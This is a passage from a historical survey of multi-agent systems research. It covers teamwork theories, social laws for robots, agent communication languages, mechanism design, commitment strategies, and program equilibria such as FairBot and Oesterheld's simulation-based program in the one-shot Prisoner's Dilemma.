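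Mutual belief is also hard to reach if messages can get lost. Member A can't be sure that B received a message until B replies, B can't be sure that the reply arrived until A replies in turn, and no number of replies is enough to establish mutual belief. Levesque and colleagues assume that members can always reach it eventually, but suggest an expiry date for cases where they can't. Friedenberg and Halpern (2023) later showed in *Joint Behavior and Common Belief* that requiring mutual belief is too strong. They give examples of joint behaviour without it and propose a weaker condition tied to the members' actions.

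### Shared plans and a team of simulated helicopters

People who jointly commit to making dinner must still decide who cooks what. In *Collaborative plans for complex group action*, Grosz and Kraus (1996) imagine that Kate will make an appetiser, Dan will make lasagne, and the two will make dessert together. Both must know how they will make the dessert. Kate also needs to believe that Dan has a way to make the lasagne, but she doesn't need to know his recipe. The two must also avoid needing the same pan at the same time.

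The SharedPlans theory lists what a group needs to have a collaborative plan. Its members must agree on a recipe for the whole task, though the recipe may have gaps. Each must intend that the group succeed and that the others succeed at their parts. Some member or subgroup must also have a plan for each step. Intending that a partner succeed is different from intending to do something oneself. If Kate and Dan are cooking a meal together, Kate's intention that Dan succeed gives her a reason to leave the pan free for him or to tell him that the oven is broken. Agents can also contract out a step, such as by hiring someone to make the dessert.

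Levesque and colleagues did not explore how a computer could apply their logic, and Grosz and Kraus offered their theory as a specification for designers rather than a program. In 1997 Milind Tambe published STEAM, a working model of teamwork that combined the two theories. As Tambe recounts in *Towards Flexible Teamwork*, STEAM grew out of failures in an earlier system of simulated attack helicopters. Each pilot program had hand-written instructions for coordinating with the others in foreseen situations. These worked for two or three pilots, but as the helicopter company grew and its missions became more complex, it began to fail in ways nobody had anticipated. In one extreme case, every helicopter ran out of ammunition and the company failed to infer that its mission was over.

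Tambe's team first tried to write a new instruction for each failure. But they could discover failures only by running the simulation, and instructions about helicopters were useless for other tasks. STEAM instead has about 300 general teamwork rules that a designer can reuse in another domain. A program running STEAM marks each activity as belonging to the whole team, a subteam or one member. Before a team activity starts, one member requests it and all the others must confirm.

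| Failure in the earlier system | How STEAM addresses it |
|---|---|
| The commander broke off an attack and flew home alone | A member who finds that a team activity is over must tell the others |
| A scout crashed, and the company waited for its report indefinitely | Members track whether others can still do their parts, and reassign the work if not |
| One pilot read its orders first and left without the rest | Nobody starts until every member has confirmed |
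| The orders assigned nobody to scout, so everyone waited | The team forms a joint intention to replan, and a member can volunteer |

Full mutual belief would require a lot of radio traffic, so STEAM compares the burden and risk of each message with the harm that silence could do to the team. A designer can also specify which information a later step needs. For example, a scout reporting the end of its mission includes the enemy's coordinates, which the others need to choose their positions.

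Tambe's group used STEAM for three teams. Two of them had up to sixteen pilots and flew in a commercially developed simulator for military training, and the third played simulated football in the RoboCup tournament. Every member was a program built to serve its team. Under STEAM, no joint commitment forms if a member refuses a request, and Tambe left negotiation after a refusal to future work. Tambe also complained that most builders of practical multi-agent systems had not used the available theories of teamwork. Critics now accuse the builders of language-model agents of neglecting these tools, but this neglect was already a problem inside the field.

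### Rules that prevent collisions

*On social laws for artificial agent societies* (Shoham and Tennenholtz, 1995) describes a Stanford project that planned to put about a hundred robots in a new building and let members of the department program them individually. No single programmer could control all the robots, and if the robots had to negotiate or appeal to a central controller whenever two came close to colliding, they might do little else. Shoham and Tennenholtz proposed social laws, which are restrictions that every programmer accepts in advance because everyone else accepts them too. For example, if all robots keep to the right of a path, no two will meet head-on.

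They tested the idea on an n-by-n grid. Each robot receives destinations at random times, and robots collide if they occupy the same square. Their simplest law makes every robot follow the same fixed route, which snakes through the entire grid. Since all the robots move at the same speed, none can catch another, and they need no sensors. But on a 100-by-100 grid, a robot whose destination is the square just behind it has to pass through nearly 10,000 squares to get there.

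A better law lets each robot take any shortest route from a square near the bottom right corner to the top left corner, so every step takes it up or to the left. The robot then follows the top row and the right-hand column back to its starting point. Two robots that set out at different times are always at different distances from the top left corner, so they can never be on the same square on the way there. A full circuit takes about 4n steps, or 400 on the same grid, and a robot can visit several destinations on the way if they lie on one route.

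Robots that can see the neighbouring squares can do better still. Shoham and Tennenholtz add one-way main roads, priority rules at junctions and separate rules for the blocks between the roads. If there are few robots for the size of the grid, a trip that would take a lone robot t steps takes roughly t + 2n steps under these rules. On long trips, a robot uses almost no more energy than it would alone.

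A designer might prefer to have a computer find social laws. In the general version of the problem, each agent has a set of possible states, some of which it may need to reach. A law forbids certain actions in certain states. It is useful if an agent can always get from any of these important states to any other, whatever the other law-abiding agents do. The law must therefore forbid enough to stop others from ruining an agent's plans, but still leave the agent enough allowed actions to form a plan.

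Shoham and Tennenholtz prove that finding a useful law is NP-complete. A computer can check a proposed law quickly, but nobody knows a method that finds one quickly in every case. Their proof encodes a standard logic puzzle, in which variables must be set to true or false so that every condition on a list is true. Each condition becomes a step that an agent has to take, and each way of satisfying it becomes an action that works only if the law forbids the opposite action, so a useful law would solve the puzzle.

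The problem becomes tractable if each state offers few actions, the number of important states is fixed, every plan is short, and every plan passes through a predictable sequence of states. Dropping any one of the last three restrictions makes the problem NP-complete again. The problem is also tractable when an agent has a few nearly independent parts, such as a robot's position and the angle of its arm. Slow computation matters less here than in ordinary planning because a designer has to find the law only once.

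The robot results remained a demonstration on a grid that Shoham and Tennenholtz call idealised, and they assume that every robot obeys the laws. They ask how vulnerable such a society would be to rogue agents but do not answer. Tennenholtz (1998) acknowledges that when agents have different designers, obeying some laws may be irrational, and that the theory had neglected this. Keeping to the right needs no enforcement, because a robot that drives on the left among obedient robots will crash, but a law requiring both players to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma would need it.

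### The meaning of a request

Social laws reduce agents' need to exchange messages but don't remove it. Botti traces the common agent languages, KQML and FIPA's later FIPA-ACL, to the philosophers J. L. Austin and John Searle, who studied how people perform actions by speaking, such as requesting or promising something. A message in either language therefore specifies both its content and the act it performs.

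FIPA (2002) defined 22 such acts in a logic of belief and intention. For each act, it gave the conditions under which an agent may send the message and the effect that the sender can hope for. Agent i may inform agent j that φ is true only if:

Bᵢφ ∧ ¬Bᵢ(Bifⱼφ ∨ Uifⱼφ)

The first part means that i believes φ, and the second means that i does not believe j already has an opinion about φ, whether firm or uncertain. The hoped-for effect is Bⱼφ, that j comes to believe φ. For a request, i must believe that j is the one who would perform the action, and must not believe that j already intends to do it. The hoped-for effect is that j performs the action, though j remains free to ignore the request.

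FIPA's list of communicative acts contains no act of promising. The closest is "agree", which is defined as informing the other agent that one intends to do something. Suppose an agent agrees to deliver a box and later drops the intention. It has broken no rule, because its message was true when sent. An agent that accepts a standing request can likewise back out by sending a refusal, without paying the penalty that a levelled commitment contract would charge. The standard therefore had no formal equivalent of the credible commitments that bargaining between rivals depends on.

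Its conditions also work poorly between rivals. A program that claims to have a letter that doesn't exist, to get a better delivery route, violates the rule for informing because it doesn't believe its own claim, but the other program has no way to discover this. The rule also hinders honest negotiators. If two programs have settled on a price of 5, neither may close the talks by informing the other of that price, because each believes the other already knows it.

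Singh (1999), in *A Social Semantics for Agent Communication Languages*, objected to defining messages by private beliefs and intentions. Independently built agents may store information in very different ways, so an observer has no single way to determine what they believe. FIPA itself conceded that it had not solved the problem of testing whether an agent conforms to the definitions. Singh wanted the meaning of a message to depend on social conventions instead. A promise would then create a public obligation whatever the sender privately intends, and anyone who can see the messages and the later actions could check whether the sender kept the promise.

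Both languages went into use, mostly in systems under one organisation's control. KQML split into dialects, so agents from different vendors still could not communicate in the late 1990s. FIPA had 56 member organisations by June 2002, but it required a conforming agent to support only one of the 22 acts, the one for saying that it had not understood a message. Labrou, Finin and Peng, one of whom had helped to design KQML, complained that the debate about formal meaning had drawn attention away from practical problems that developers needed to solve.

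### Payments that make honesty pay

FIPA required agents to be sincere but could not check whether they were. Mechanism design instead assumes that agents will lie when lying helps them, and looks for rules under which lying does not help.

Suppose three contractors could do a task at costs of 20, 35 and 50, and each contractor's cost is known only to itself. Each submits a sealed bid. The lowest bidder gets the task, but the buyer pays it the second-lowest bid. If all three bid their true costs, the contractor with a cost of 20 wins, receives 35 and gains 15. The table shows what happens if one contractor lies while the other two are honest.

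| Contractor's cost | Gain from an honest bid | False bid | Result of the false bid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 15 | 40 | Another contractor wins, so it gains 0 |
| 35 | 0 | 15 | It wins and receives 20, so it loses 15 |
| 50 | 0 | 15 | It wins and receives 20, so it loses 30 |

The cheapest contractor also can't raise its payment by bidding 34, or lower it by bidding 10, because the payment depends only on the others' bids. If a contractor's cost is c and its rivals' lowest bid is b, winning earns it b − c, so it wants to win when b is above c and lose when b is below c. Bidding c ensures this whatever the others bid. A false bid either leaves the result unchanged or makes the contractor win at a loss or miss a profitable task.

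If the buyer instead paid the winner its own bid, the cheapest contractor would want to bid just under 35 but would have to guess that figure. A wrong guess could give the task to a contractor with a higher cost. The economist William Vickrey had analysed the second-price rule for ordinary sales in 1961. The rule does not protect the buyer from collusion. If the contractor with a cost of 35 agrees to stay away, the price rises to 50, and the two contractors can share the extra 15.

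Noam Nisan and Amir Ronen coined the term "algorithmic mechanism design" in 1999 for the study of such rules when computation is also limited. Their main example was how to divide many tasks among machines with different owners so that the last task finishes as early as possible. Holding a separate second-price auction for each task makes honesty the best strategy for the owners, but it can divide the work badly. If one machine needs 9 minutes for each of two tasks and another needs 10, the first gets both tasks and finishes after 18 minutes, although the machines could finish in 10 by taking one task each. Nisan and Ronen proved that no deterministic rule that makes honesty the best strategy can guarantee a finishing time less than twice the shortest possible. This limit comes from the owners' incentives, so faster computers would not remove it.

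Economists usually sought one mechanism for a broad class of situations. In *Complexity of Mechanism Design* (2002), Conitzer and Sandholm proposed having a computer design a new one for each situation. They showed that when agents can't pay each other, finding the best mechanism is NP-complete if each combination of reported preferences must lead to one definite outcome. If the mechanism may choose by lottery, the problem becomes tractable, and the result is never worse than without a lottery and sometimes better.

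A small example shows how a lottery can help. A computing centre offers long and short slots, and a user is equally likely to have a long or a short job. Users with long jobs value a long slot at 10 and a short one at 2, while users with short jobs value them at 10 and 9. Giving someone a long slot reduces the benefit to other people by 4, while a short slot doesn't affect them. The centre would like to match slots to jobs, but users with short jobs would claim to have long ones because they value long slots slightly more. Without a lottery, its best option is to give everyone a long slot, for a net benefit of 6 per user.

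Now suppose that anyone who asks for a long slot gets it with probability 0.9 and otherwise gets nothing. A user with a short job expects 9 either way and has no reason to lie, while one with a long job expects 9 by being honest and 2 by lying. The average net benefit rises to (9 + 0.9 × 6)/2 = 7.2. The lottery also makes computation easier. Because a probability can take any value between 0 and 1, the computer can use linear programming, a standard method for finding the best values under limits of this kind, instead of searching through combinations of definite outcomes.

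Auctions came into very wide use during this period, while automated mechanism design remained mainly a research subject. In the early 2000s, search engines began selling advertising space through a variant of the second-price auction, in which each winner pays about the next-highest bid. Bidding honestly is the best strategy under this rule when one space is for sale, but no longer when there are several.

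### The advantage of committing first

A mechanism designer chooses the rules for everyone, but a player who can commit only itself may still change how others act. In 2006 Conitzer and Sandholm asked how to compute the best strategy for a leader to commit to before a follower chooses. In this example, the leader picks the row, and its payoff is listed first.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
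| **Bottom** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

If both choose at the same time, the leader should play Top, because it gives the leader 1 more than Bottom whatever the follower does. The follower expects this and plays Left, so each gets 1. But if the leader first commits to Bottom, the follower does better with Right, and the leader gets 2. The follower still gets 1, so this commitment is a Pareto improvement.

The leader can do better still by committing to play Top with some probability p and Bottom otherwise. The follower expects p from Left and 1 − p from Right, so Right is at least as good as long as p is no more than 1/2. If the follower plays Right, the leader expects 3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + p, which is highest at p = 1/2, where it gets 2.5. The follower is then indifferent, and the calculation assumes that it chooses Right. Playing Top 49 per cent of the time removes the need for this assumption and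 still gives the leader an expected 2.49. The follower does worse in either case, as its expected payoff falls to about 0.5.

The general method repeats this calculation for every possible choice by the follower. Each time, it finds the leader's best mix among those that make that choice the follower's best reply, and it then picks the best of the results. Each step is a linear program, so the method is fast for two players. The problem becomes NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as the NP-complete ones, with three players or when the leader is unsure of the follower's payoffs. In *Commitment to Correlated Strategies* (2011), Conitzer and Korzhyk merged the steps into a single linear program and used it to give a simple proof that a leader does at least as well as in any correlated equilibrium, an arrangement in which a mediator such as a traffic light advises each player and nobody gains by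 ignoring the advice. Sauerberg and Oesterheld continued this line of work at AAMAS with *Computing Optimal Commitments to Strategies and Outcome-Conditional Utility Transfers* (2024), which lets the leader also commit to payments that depend on the outcome.

Optimal commitment soon had a practical use. Police can't guard every entrance to an airport, and an attacker can watch their patrols before choosing a target, so the police are in the leader's position. Tambe's group developed a method for computing the optimal commitment that was fast enough to use even when the police did not know which type of attacker they faced. From 2007, police at Los Angeles International Airport used the group's software to randomise vehicle checkpoints and dog patrols.

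The airport fits the theory unusually well because it is clear who leads, whereas in Chicken both drivers want to lead. The theory also requires the follower to know the leader's strategy. An attacker at the airport can watch patrols for months and estimate how often each entrance has a guard. A program that meets another only once sees a single action, so it can't tell whether the other program picks its actions at random with equal odds or always picks the same one, unless it can inspect the other's code.

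## Cooperation between programs that resemble or read each other, 1984 to 2019

A program may be able to predict what another program will do by reading its code. Resemblance can also help, because two copies of a program act alike when they face the same choice. Since 1984, economists, multi-agent researchers and safety researchers have used these facts to argue that players can cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma played only once. All three groups published proofs, so readers can compare their assumptions and results and see who cited whom.

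### Agents that reason alike

Most early research on multi-agent systems assumed that the agents had no conflicting goals. *Deals Among Rational Agents* (Rosenschein and Genesereth, 1985) called this the "benevolent agent assumption" and dropped it. Its examples include automated secretaries that arrange a meeting for different owners, and military vehicles from opposing armies that would both rather avoid a fight. The online post *Collaboration-by-Design versus Emergent Collaboration* raises an objection that the 1985 paper had already made. According to Rosenschein's history of early multi-agent research at Hebrew University, the book *Rules of Encounter* drew on nine years of articles that began with this paper.

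In their model, each agent announces a move together with a list of joint outcomes it would accept. If an outcome is on every list, the agents must carry it out, and a fair arbiter chooses one if there are several. If no outcome is on every list, each agent makes the move it announced.

Suppose two agents play the Prisoner's Dilemma this way. Each lists its favourite outcome, in which it defects and the other cooperates, and neither lists the outcome in which it alone cooperates. An agent that expects the other to be rational can infer that its favourite won't be on the other's list, so adding mutual cooperation to its own list can't hurt and may help. Both agents reason this way, so mutual cooperation is the only outcome on both lists, and each agent gets −1 instead of −2. As with a contract, this works only if someone can enforce the result, in this case the arbiter.

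Much of the paper concerns what an agent may assume about the other agent's reasoning. The weakest assumption is that the other may act at random, and a stronger one is that it acts rationally. An agent can also assume that the other's choice is already fixed, whatever the agent itself chooses. The proof for the Prisoner's Dilemma combines this last assumption with rationality.

For harder games, Rosenschein and Genesereth add the assumption of "similar bargainers", which means that each agent will accept any payoff the other would accept. One of their games has four outcomes: both agents get 3, both get 2, the first gets 5 and the second gets nothing, or the second gets 5 and the first gets nothing.

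| Lowest payoff each agent accepts | Outcomes on both lists | Payoff to each |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | None | No deal |
| 3 | Both get 3 | 3 |
| 2 | Both get 3, or both get 2 | 3 or 2 |

Each agent sets its minimum at 3 because it reasons as if its own choice of minimum also determined the other's. Rosenschein and Genesereth concede that this reasoning requires comparing one agent's payoffs with another's, which utility theory does not ordinarily allow. They also notice that it fails in Chicken. If an agent expects the other to accept as little as 2, it does better to hold out for 5, but if both hold out, they reach no deal.

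The model of deals extended earlier work in which the agents had neither messages nor an arbiter. Genesereth, Ginsberg and Rosenschein described that work in *Cooperation without Communication*, a 1984 report followed by a conference paper with the same title in 1986. They examined several assumptions about whether the agents' choices are independent, and showed the advantages of judging the rationality of whole decision procedures instead of single actions. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent that compares actions finds that defecting is better whatever the other does. An agent that compares procedures, and is sure that the other runs the same one, only has to compare mutual cooperation with mutual defection, and it prefers cooperation. Rosenschein and Genesereth report that this approach could not handle games in which several outcomes were equally good for everyone, because without messages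 the agents had no way to aim for the same one.

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) traces the basic argument to the game theorist Anatol Rapoport in the 1960s. It quotes a comparison with two good students who will necessarily get the same answer to the same sum. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter called such reasoning "superrationality" and thought the players needed to know only that they were similarly capable of reasoning. Genesereth and colleagues' argument about procedures requires a closer match between the players, since two equally capable players may still reason differently.

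With the payoffs from the table at the start, cooperating is better than defecting if the probability r that the other player makes the same choice as you is above 3/4. You expect −r − 3(1 − r) = −3 + 2r if you cooperate and −2r if you defect. Real players seldom know r, although later experiments gave agents a signal of how similar they were.

Many decision theorists reject the calculation. Howard, in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1988), considers the strongest argument for defecting to be that it yields more whatever the other player does. If the other player's choice is fixed, as Rosenschein and Genesereth assumed for their deals, switching to cooperation lowers your payoff by 1 however large r is. Causal decision theory counts only the effects of your choice, so it recommends defecting even against an exact copy of yourself. Evidential decision theory accepts the calculation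 because it treats your choice as evidence about the other player's.

Safety researchers later looked for a third position. Their standard example is Newcomb's problem, in which you can take a closed box alone or take it together with a second box containing a thousand dollars. A reliable predictor has put a million dollars in the closed box only if it foresaw that you would take that box alone. Whatever the closed box contains, taking both yields a thousand dollars more, yet people who take one box end up richer. Under functional decision theory, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares set out in 2017, you choose the output of your decision procedure that would be best, given that the predictor has in effect run the same procedure. You therefore take one box, and you cooperate with a copy of yourself. Genesereth and colleagues had also moved from judging actions to judging procedures thirty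 years earlier, but they studied what agents could achieve under particular assumptions about each other, while the safety researchers wanted a general theory of choice.

### Programs that cooperate only with exact copies

Players who can read each other's code don't have to assume that they are alike. According to *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem* (LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2014), the first solutions came from the economist R. Preston McAfee in 1984 and from J. V. Howard in 1988. They independently found the same program, which cooperates if the opponent's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. LaVictoire and colleagues point out that the two versions would have defected against each other, because Howard wrote his in BASIC and McAfee wrote his as a formula in the mathematical theory of computation.

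It isn't obvious that such a program can exist. The economist Mikio Nakayama explains in *Kinship-Recognition and Self-Sacrifice in Prisoners' Dilemma* (2000) that a program in Howard's setting receives its opponent's code but not its own. It can't contain a full copy of itself, because that copy would have to contain another copy, and so on forever. Programmers solve this by storing a description of the rest of the program, along with instructions for rebuilding the whole text from it.

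Moshe Tennenholtz, the co-author of the work on social laws, arrived at the same program from another direction. Tennenholtz, in *Program Equilibrium* (2004), starts from John von Neumann's observation that a computer program is both a list of instructions and a file that other programs can read. Several users submit programs to a shared computer, for example to decide whether to let others use their disk space. Every program can refer directly to the text of every other program and to its own, which removes the problem of self-reference. The program for two players in the Prisoner's Dilemma is:

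*If the two programs have the same text, cooperate. Otherwise, defect.*

A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of the game in which the players choose programs instead of moves. If both players submit this program, the texts match, so both programs cooperate and each player gets −1. If one player submits a different program, the texts no longer match, so the other player's program defects and the player who switched gets at most −2. Neither player can gain by changing programs alone, so the pair is a program equilibrium. Mutual defection also remains an equilibrium outcome, because two programs that always defect are in equilibrium with each other.

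The equilibrium is fragile because the proof uses only the program's text. If one player adds a space, the program still follows the same rule, but the comparison fails and both programs defect. Players who want to cooperate must therefore agree on an exact version first.

| | Original text | Text with an extra space |
|---|---|---|
| **Original text** | −1, −1 | −2, −2 |
| **Text with an extra space** | −2, −2 | −1, −1 |

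Tennenholtz's program, like Zlotkin and Rosenschein's rules, depends on a meeting of engineers. The engineers still need to choose the program's text together, but they no longer need anyone to enforce the agreement, because each program checks that the other is the agreed one.

Tennenholtz's main new result applies to any game with any finite number of players. For each player i, the threat point vᵢ is the lowest payoff to which the others can hold that player:

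vᵢ = min over s₋ᵢ of max over sᵢ of uᵢ(sᵢ, s₋ᵢ)

Any combination of strategies that gives every player at least vᵢ can be produced by some program equilibrium. If all the texts match, each program plays its part in the combination. If one player's text differs, the other programs play the strategies that hold that player to its threat point. Economists had proved similar "folk theorems" for games that the same players repeat many times, where the threat of later punishment deters players from deviating. Tennenholtz obtained the result for a game played once.

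In Chicken, the threat point is −1, because a driver can still yield when the other is sure to dare. The players can therefore make mutual yielding stable with programs that yield if their texts match and dare otherwise. A driver who deviates gets −1 at best instead of 0. But the stray space now does much more harm, because both programs find a mismatch and dare, and each player gets −10. The theorem also supports the outcomes in which one driver dares and the other yields, so it does not determine which agreement the drivers should make.

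Nakayama had already tried to make the copying program less strict. His "kinship-recognizing program" cooperates with a whole family of similar programs as well as with exact copies of itself. He proved that such programs exist but that none can recognise the members of another family. He also proved that for each one there is a self-sacrificing program, which cooperates with members of the family while they defect.

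### Programs that search for a proof

A more flexible program would check what its opponent does, regardless of how the opponent's code is written. The simplest way to check is to run that code. Contributors to *Reformalizing PD*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, worried that if program A runs B to see what B does, and B runs A to see what A does, neither ever finishes.

van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2011), in *Program equilibrium*, looked instead for combinations of actions that are consistent with all the programs at once. Such combinations may not be unique. If each program copies the other's action, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both consistent. If one program copies and the other does the opposite, no combination is consistent. Barasz and colleagues object that the method therefore doesn't tell a program what to do.

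In their own solution, a program reasons about its opponent instead of running it. A program they call FairBot searches for a mathematical proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, and cooperates if a proof exists and otherwise defects. The proofs use Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers, which can express statements about programs once each program is encoded as a number.

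Nobody can exploit FairBot, as long as Peano arithmetic proves only true statements. It is harder to see what happens when FairBot plays against a copy of itself, because each copy cooperates only if it can prove that the other does, which seems circular. Vladimir Slepnev, a contributor to these discussions, proved that FairBot cooperates, although one reader of *AI cooperation in practice*, a forum post about a related program, expected such a program to reason in a circle until it ran out of time and then give up.

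Slepnev's proof uses a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Suppose a formal system can prove □P → P, which means "if P has a proof, then P is true". Löb's theorem says that the system can then prove P itself. A consistent system cannot prove every statement, so it can prove □P → P only when it can also prove P.

The proof of Löb's theorem constructs a sentence L that means "if L has a proof, then P is true". The system can then reason as follows:

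1. Suppose L has a proof. The system can check proofs, so it can also prove that L has one.
2. L states that P follows if L has a proof. Together with step 1, this gives a proof of P.
3. By assumption, P is true if it has a proof, so P is true.
4. Steps 1 to 3 show that if L has a proof, then P is true. This is exactly what L states, so the system has now proved L.
5. Since L has a proof, P is true, and the system has proved P.

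Let P be the statement "FairBot cooperates with FairBot". FairBot's code makes it cooperate if P has a proof. Because this can be checked from the code, Peano arithmetic proves □P → P, and by Löb's theorem it also proves P. FairBot's search finds the proof, so both copies cooperate.

The same reasoning works for two different versions of FairBot. Let A be the statement that the first cooperates with the second, and B the statement that the second cooperates with the first. The first version acts on a proof of B and the second on a proof of A, so a proof of both statements would make both true. Applying Löb's theorem to "A and B" then shows that both versions cooperate. They can be written in different programming languages and even search for proofs in somewhat different formal systems. If McAfee and Howard had rewritten their programs as FairBots, the two programs would have cooperated.

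Two FairBots also form a program equilibrium. A player who switches to a program that defects against FairBot gets −2, because FairBot defects too, and a player who switches to one that cooperates gets at most −1, which FairBot already gets.

FairBot cooperates even with a program that always cooperates, and so gets −1 where defecting would yield 0. Barasz and colleagues designed a second program, PrudentBot, to avoid this weakness. PrudentBot cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with it and defects against a program that always defects.

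| Program | Against itself | Against FairBot | Against a program that always cooperates | Against a program that always defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact-copy program | Cooperates | Defects | Defects | Defects |
| FairBot | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates | Defects |
| PrudentBot | Cooperates | Cooperates | Defects | Defects |

PrudentBot needs a stronger formal system for the second check. FairBot defects against a program that always defects because no proof of that program's cooperation exists. Peano arithmetic can't prove that no such proof exists, since this would amount to proving its own consistency, which Kurt Gödel showed it cannot do. PrudentBot therefore adds the consistency of Peano arithmetic as an axiom. This second check has to involve a third program because FairBot and a program that always cooperates both provably cooperate with PrudentBot, so their behavior toward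 PrudentBot doesn't distinguish them.

Whether a program should exploit an unconditional cooperator is debatable. Barasz and colleagues defend doing so with the example of a person who has a cold and is deciding whether to go out. The virus could have mutated into something worse but didn't, so in a sense it cooperated, yet nobody would go out and spread it in return. The argument works for viruses, which don't predict what people will do, but it is weaker when applied to a trusting program that acts for a person.

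No program does best against every opponent, because an opponent can punish any feature of another program's code. Barasz and colleagues also stress that their setting is artificial, since it requires a perfectly reliable exchange of code and possibly very long computations. They conclude that they have shown this kind of cooperation to be possible, though not practical.

FairBot, as Barasz and colleagues define it, isn't an ordinary program, because it has to know whether a proof of any length exists. A realistic version would stop after checking all proofs up to some length N. They expected this to work for a large enough N, because logicians already knew versions of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. Andrew Critch proved a general theorem of this kind in *A Parametric, Resource-Bounded Generalization of Löb's Theorem*, which the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* published in 2019. The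 difficulty is that raising the limit also changes the statement the programs have to prove, because the programs refer to the limit. But N takes only about log N digits to write down, so the proof they need can grow much more slowly than the limit on their search. Once N is large enough, they find the proof and cooperate, though the search can still take far too long to run.

### Programs that simulate their opponent

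Caspar Oesterheld found a way to run the opponent's code without an endless loop. The program in *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) cooperates outright with a small probability ε. Otherwise, it simulates how its opponent would play against it and makes the same move.

Suppose two copies play each other and ε is 5 per cent. The first copy cooperates outright one time in twenty. Otherwise it simulates the second copy, which either cooperates outright or simulates the first, and so on. The chain is 20 runs long on average and has a 0.6 per cent chance of going beyond 100. It ends when a simulated program cooperates outright. Every program above it in the chain copies the move its simulation produces, so both players cooperate.

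To check that this is an equilibrium, suppose a deviating player's program cooperates with probability c. Oesterheld's program then cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)c. In this Prisoner's Dilemma, a player's payoff is −2, plus 2 if the other cooperates, minus 1 if it cooperates itself. The deviating player therefore expects:

−2 + 2(ε + (1 − ε)c) − c = −2 + 2ε + (1 − 2ε)c

If ε is below 1/2, the player's expected payoff is highest at c = 1, where it equals −1, so the player gains nothing by deviating. With ε at 5 per cent, a program that always defects averages −1.9 against Oesterheld's program, which averages −2.05. Oesterheld's program is therefore slightly exploitable, unlike FairBot, but it doesn't have to search for proofs.

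Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's last move. Each simulation takes the place of an earlier round. Other strategies for repeated two-player games can become programs for a single round in the same way, and the programs inherit properties of those strategies. Like FairBot, Oesterheld's program cooperates with a program that always cooperates.

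*A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) shows that these repairs are compatible, since Oesterheld's program and FairBot cooperate with each other. Oesterheld's program is certain to cooperate if FairBot does, and FairBot cooperates if it can prove that Oesterheld's program is certain to. So if such a proof exists, Oesterheld's program is certain to cooperate, and by Löb's theorem the proof does exist. Two developers could therefore each submit one of these programs and still cooperate without having agreed on a program text or even a method.

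Simulation is harder with more players. With three, each program has to simulate two others, each of which simulates two more, so for a small ε the expected number of simulations grows at every level. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer addressed this in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2025) by proving a folk theorem for programs that simulate each other and share random numbers. They also showed that without shared random numbers, such programs can't achieve everything that Tennenholtz's programs can.

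### Who knew of whom

The reference lists show that the exact-copy program was a rediscovery, and that a multi-agent researcher was among those who rediscovered it.

| Work | Earlier work it cites on this problem | Earlier work it does not cite |
|---|---|---|
| Rosenschein and Genesereth, 1985 | The philosopher Lawrence Davis | Hofstadter, McAfee |
| Tennenholtz, 2004 | An encyclopedia article | McAfee, Nakayama, Rosenschein and Genesereth |
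| Barasz and colleagues, 2014 | Hofstadter, McAfee, Howard, Tennenholtz, van der Hoek and colleagues | Nakayama, Rosenschein and Genesereth |

Tennenholtz mentions that "Howard and Danielson" had discussed moves that depend on the other player's move, and refers readers to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy for an overview, but lists no paper by either. He may mean J. V. Howard or Nigel Howard, a game theorist who had studied conditional strategies around 1970. McAfee's paper was easy to miss, since Barasz and colleagues list no journal for it, but J. V. Howard's had been in print for sixteen years. Other multi-agent researchers were also slow to notice J. V. Howard's paper. In 2010, van der Hoek and colleagues credited Tennenholtz with introducing program equilibrium. Their 2011 published version credited J. V. Howard and said Tennenholtz had formalised the idea further. Tennenholtz's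 folk theorem goes well beyond what McAfee and J. V. Howard had shown.

The safety researchers were more thorough in crediting earlier work. Barasz and colleagues credit McAfee, Howard and Tennenholtz with the exact-copy program, and review later results by economists and computer scientists. Their paper came out of a 2013 workshop at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a safety organisation in Berkeley, but LaVictoire and colleagues presented a version at a 2014 workshop on multi-agent interaction. The forum discussions behind the paper did repeat some earlier results. *Loebian cooperation version 2*, an online draft, shows that the exact-copy program is an equilibrium before it turns to cooperation based on proofs. None of the older work in this area had used Löb's theorem to obtain cooperation, so FairBot and PrudentBot were new, as were Critch's theorem and Oesterheld's program.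 Safety researchers had been contributing to the study of program equilibrium for several years before Clifton's 2020 agenda covered it.

Researchers have since borrowed ideas in the other direction too. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) includes the proof that two FairBots cooperate and form an equilibrium.

Barasz and colleagues overlook Rosenschein and Genesereth's 1985 paper on deals, which might have helped with one of their open problems. Barasz and colleagues ask how programs like theirs should choose when a game has several good outcomes and the players prefer different ones. Rosenschein and Genesereth had faced this problem in a game where one outcome gives the players 2 and 1 and another gives them 1 and 2. They suggested letting an agent offer both outcomes as a package, which the other must match exactly. Neither agent can then accept only the outcome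 it prefers, and if an arbiter tosses a coin between the two, each agent expects 1.5. The suggestion assumes an arbiter, which Barasz and colleagues wanted to do without, and it works neatly only because the game is symmetrical.

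## AI-safety agendas on cooperation and the literature they cited, 2018 to 2021

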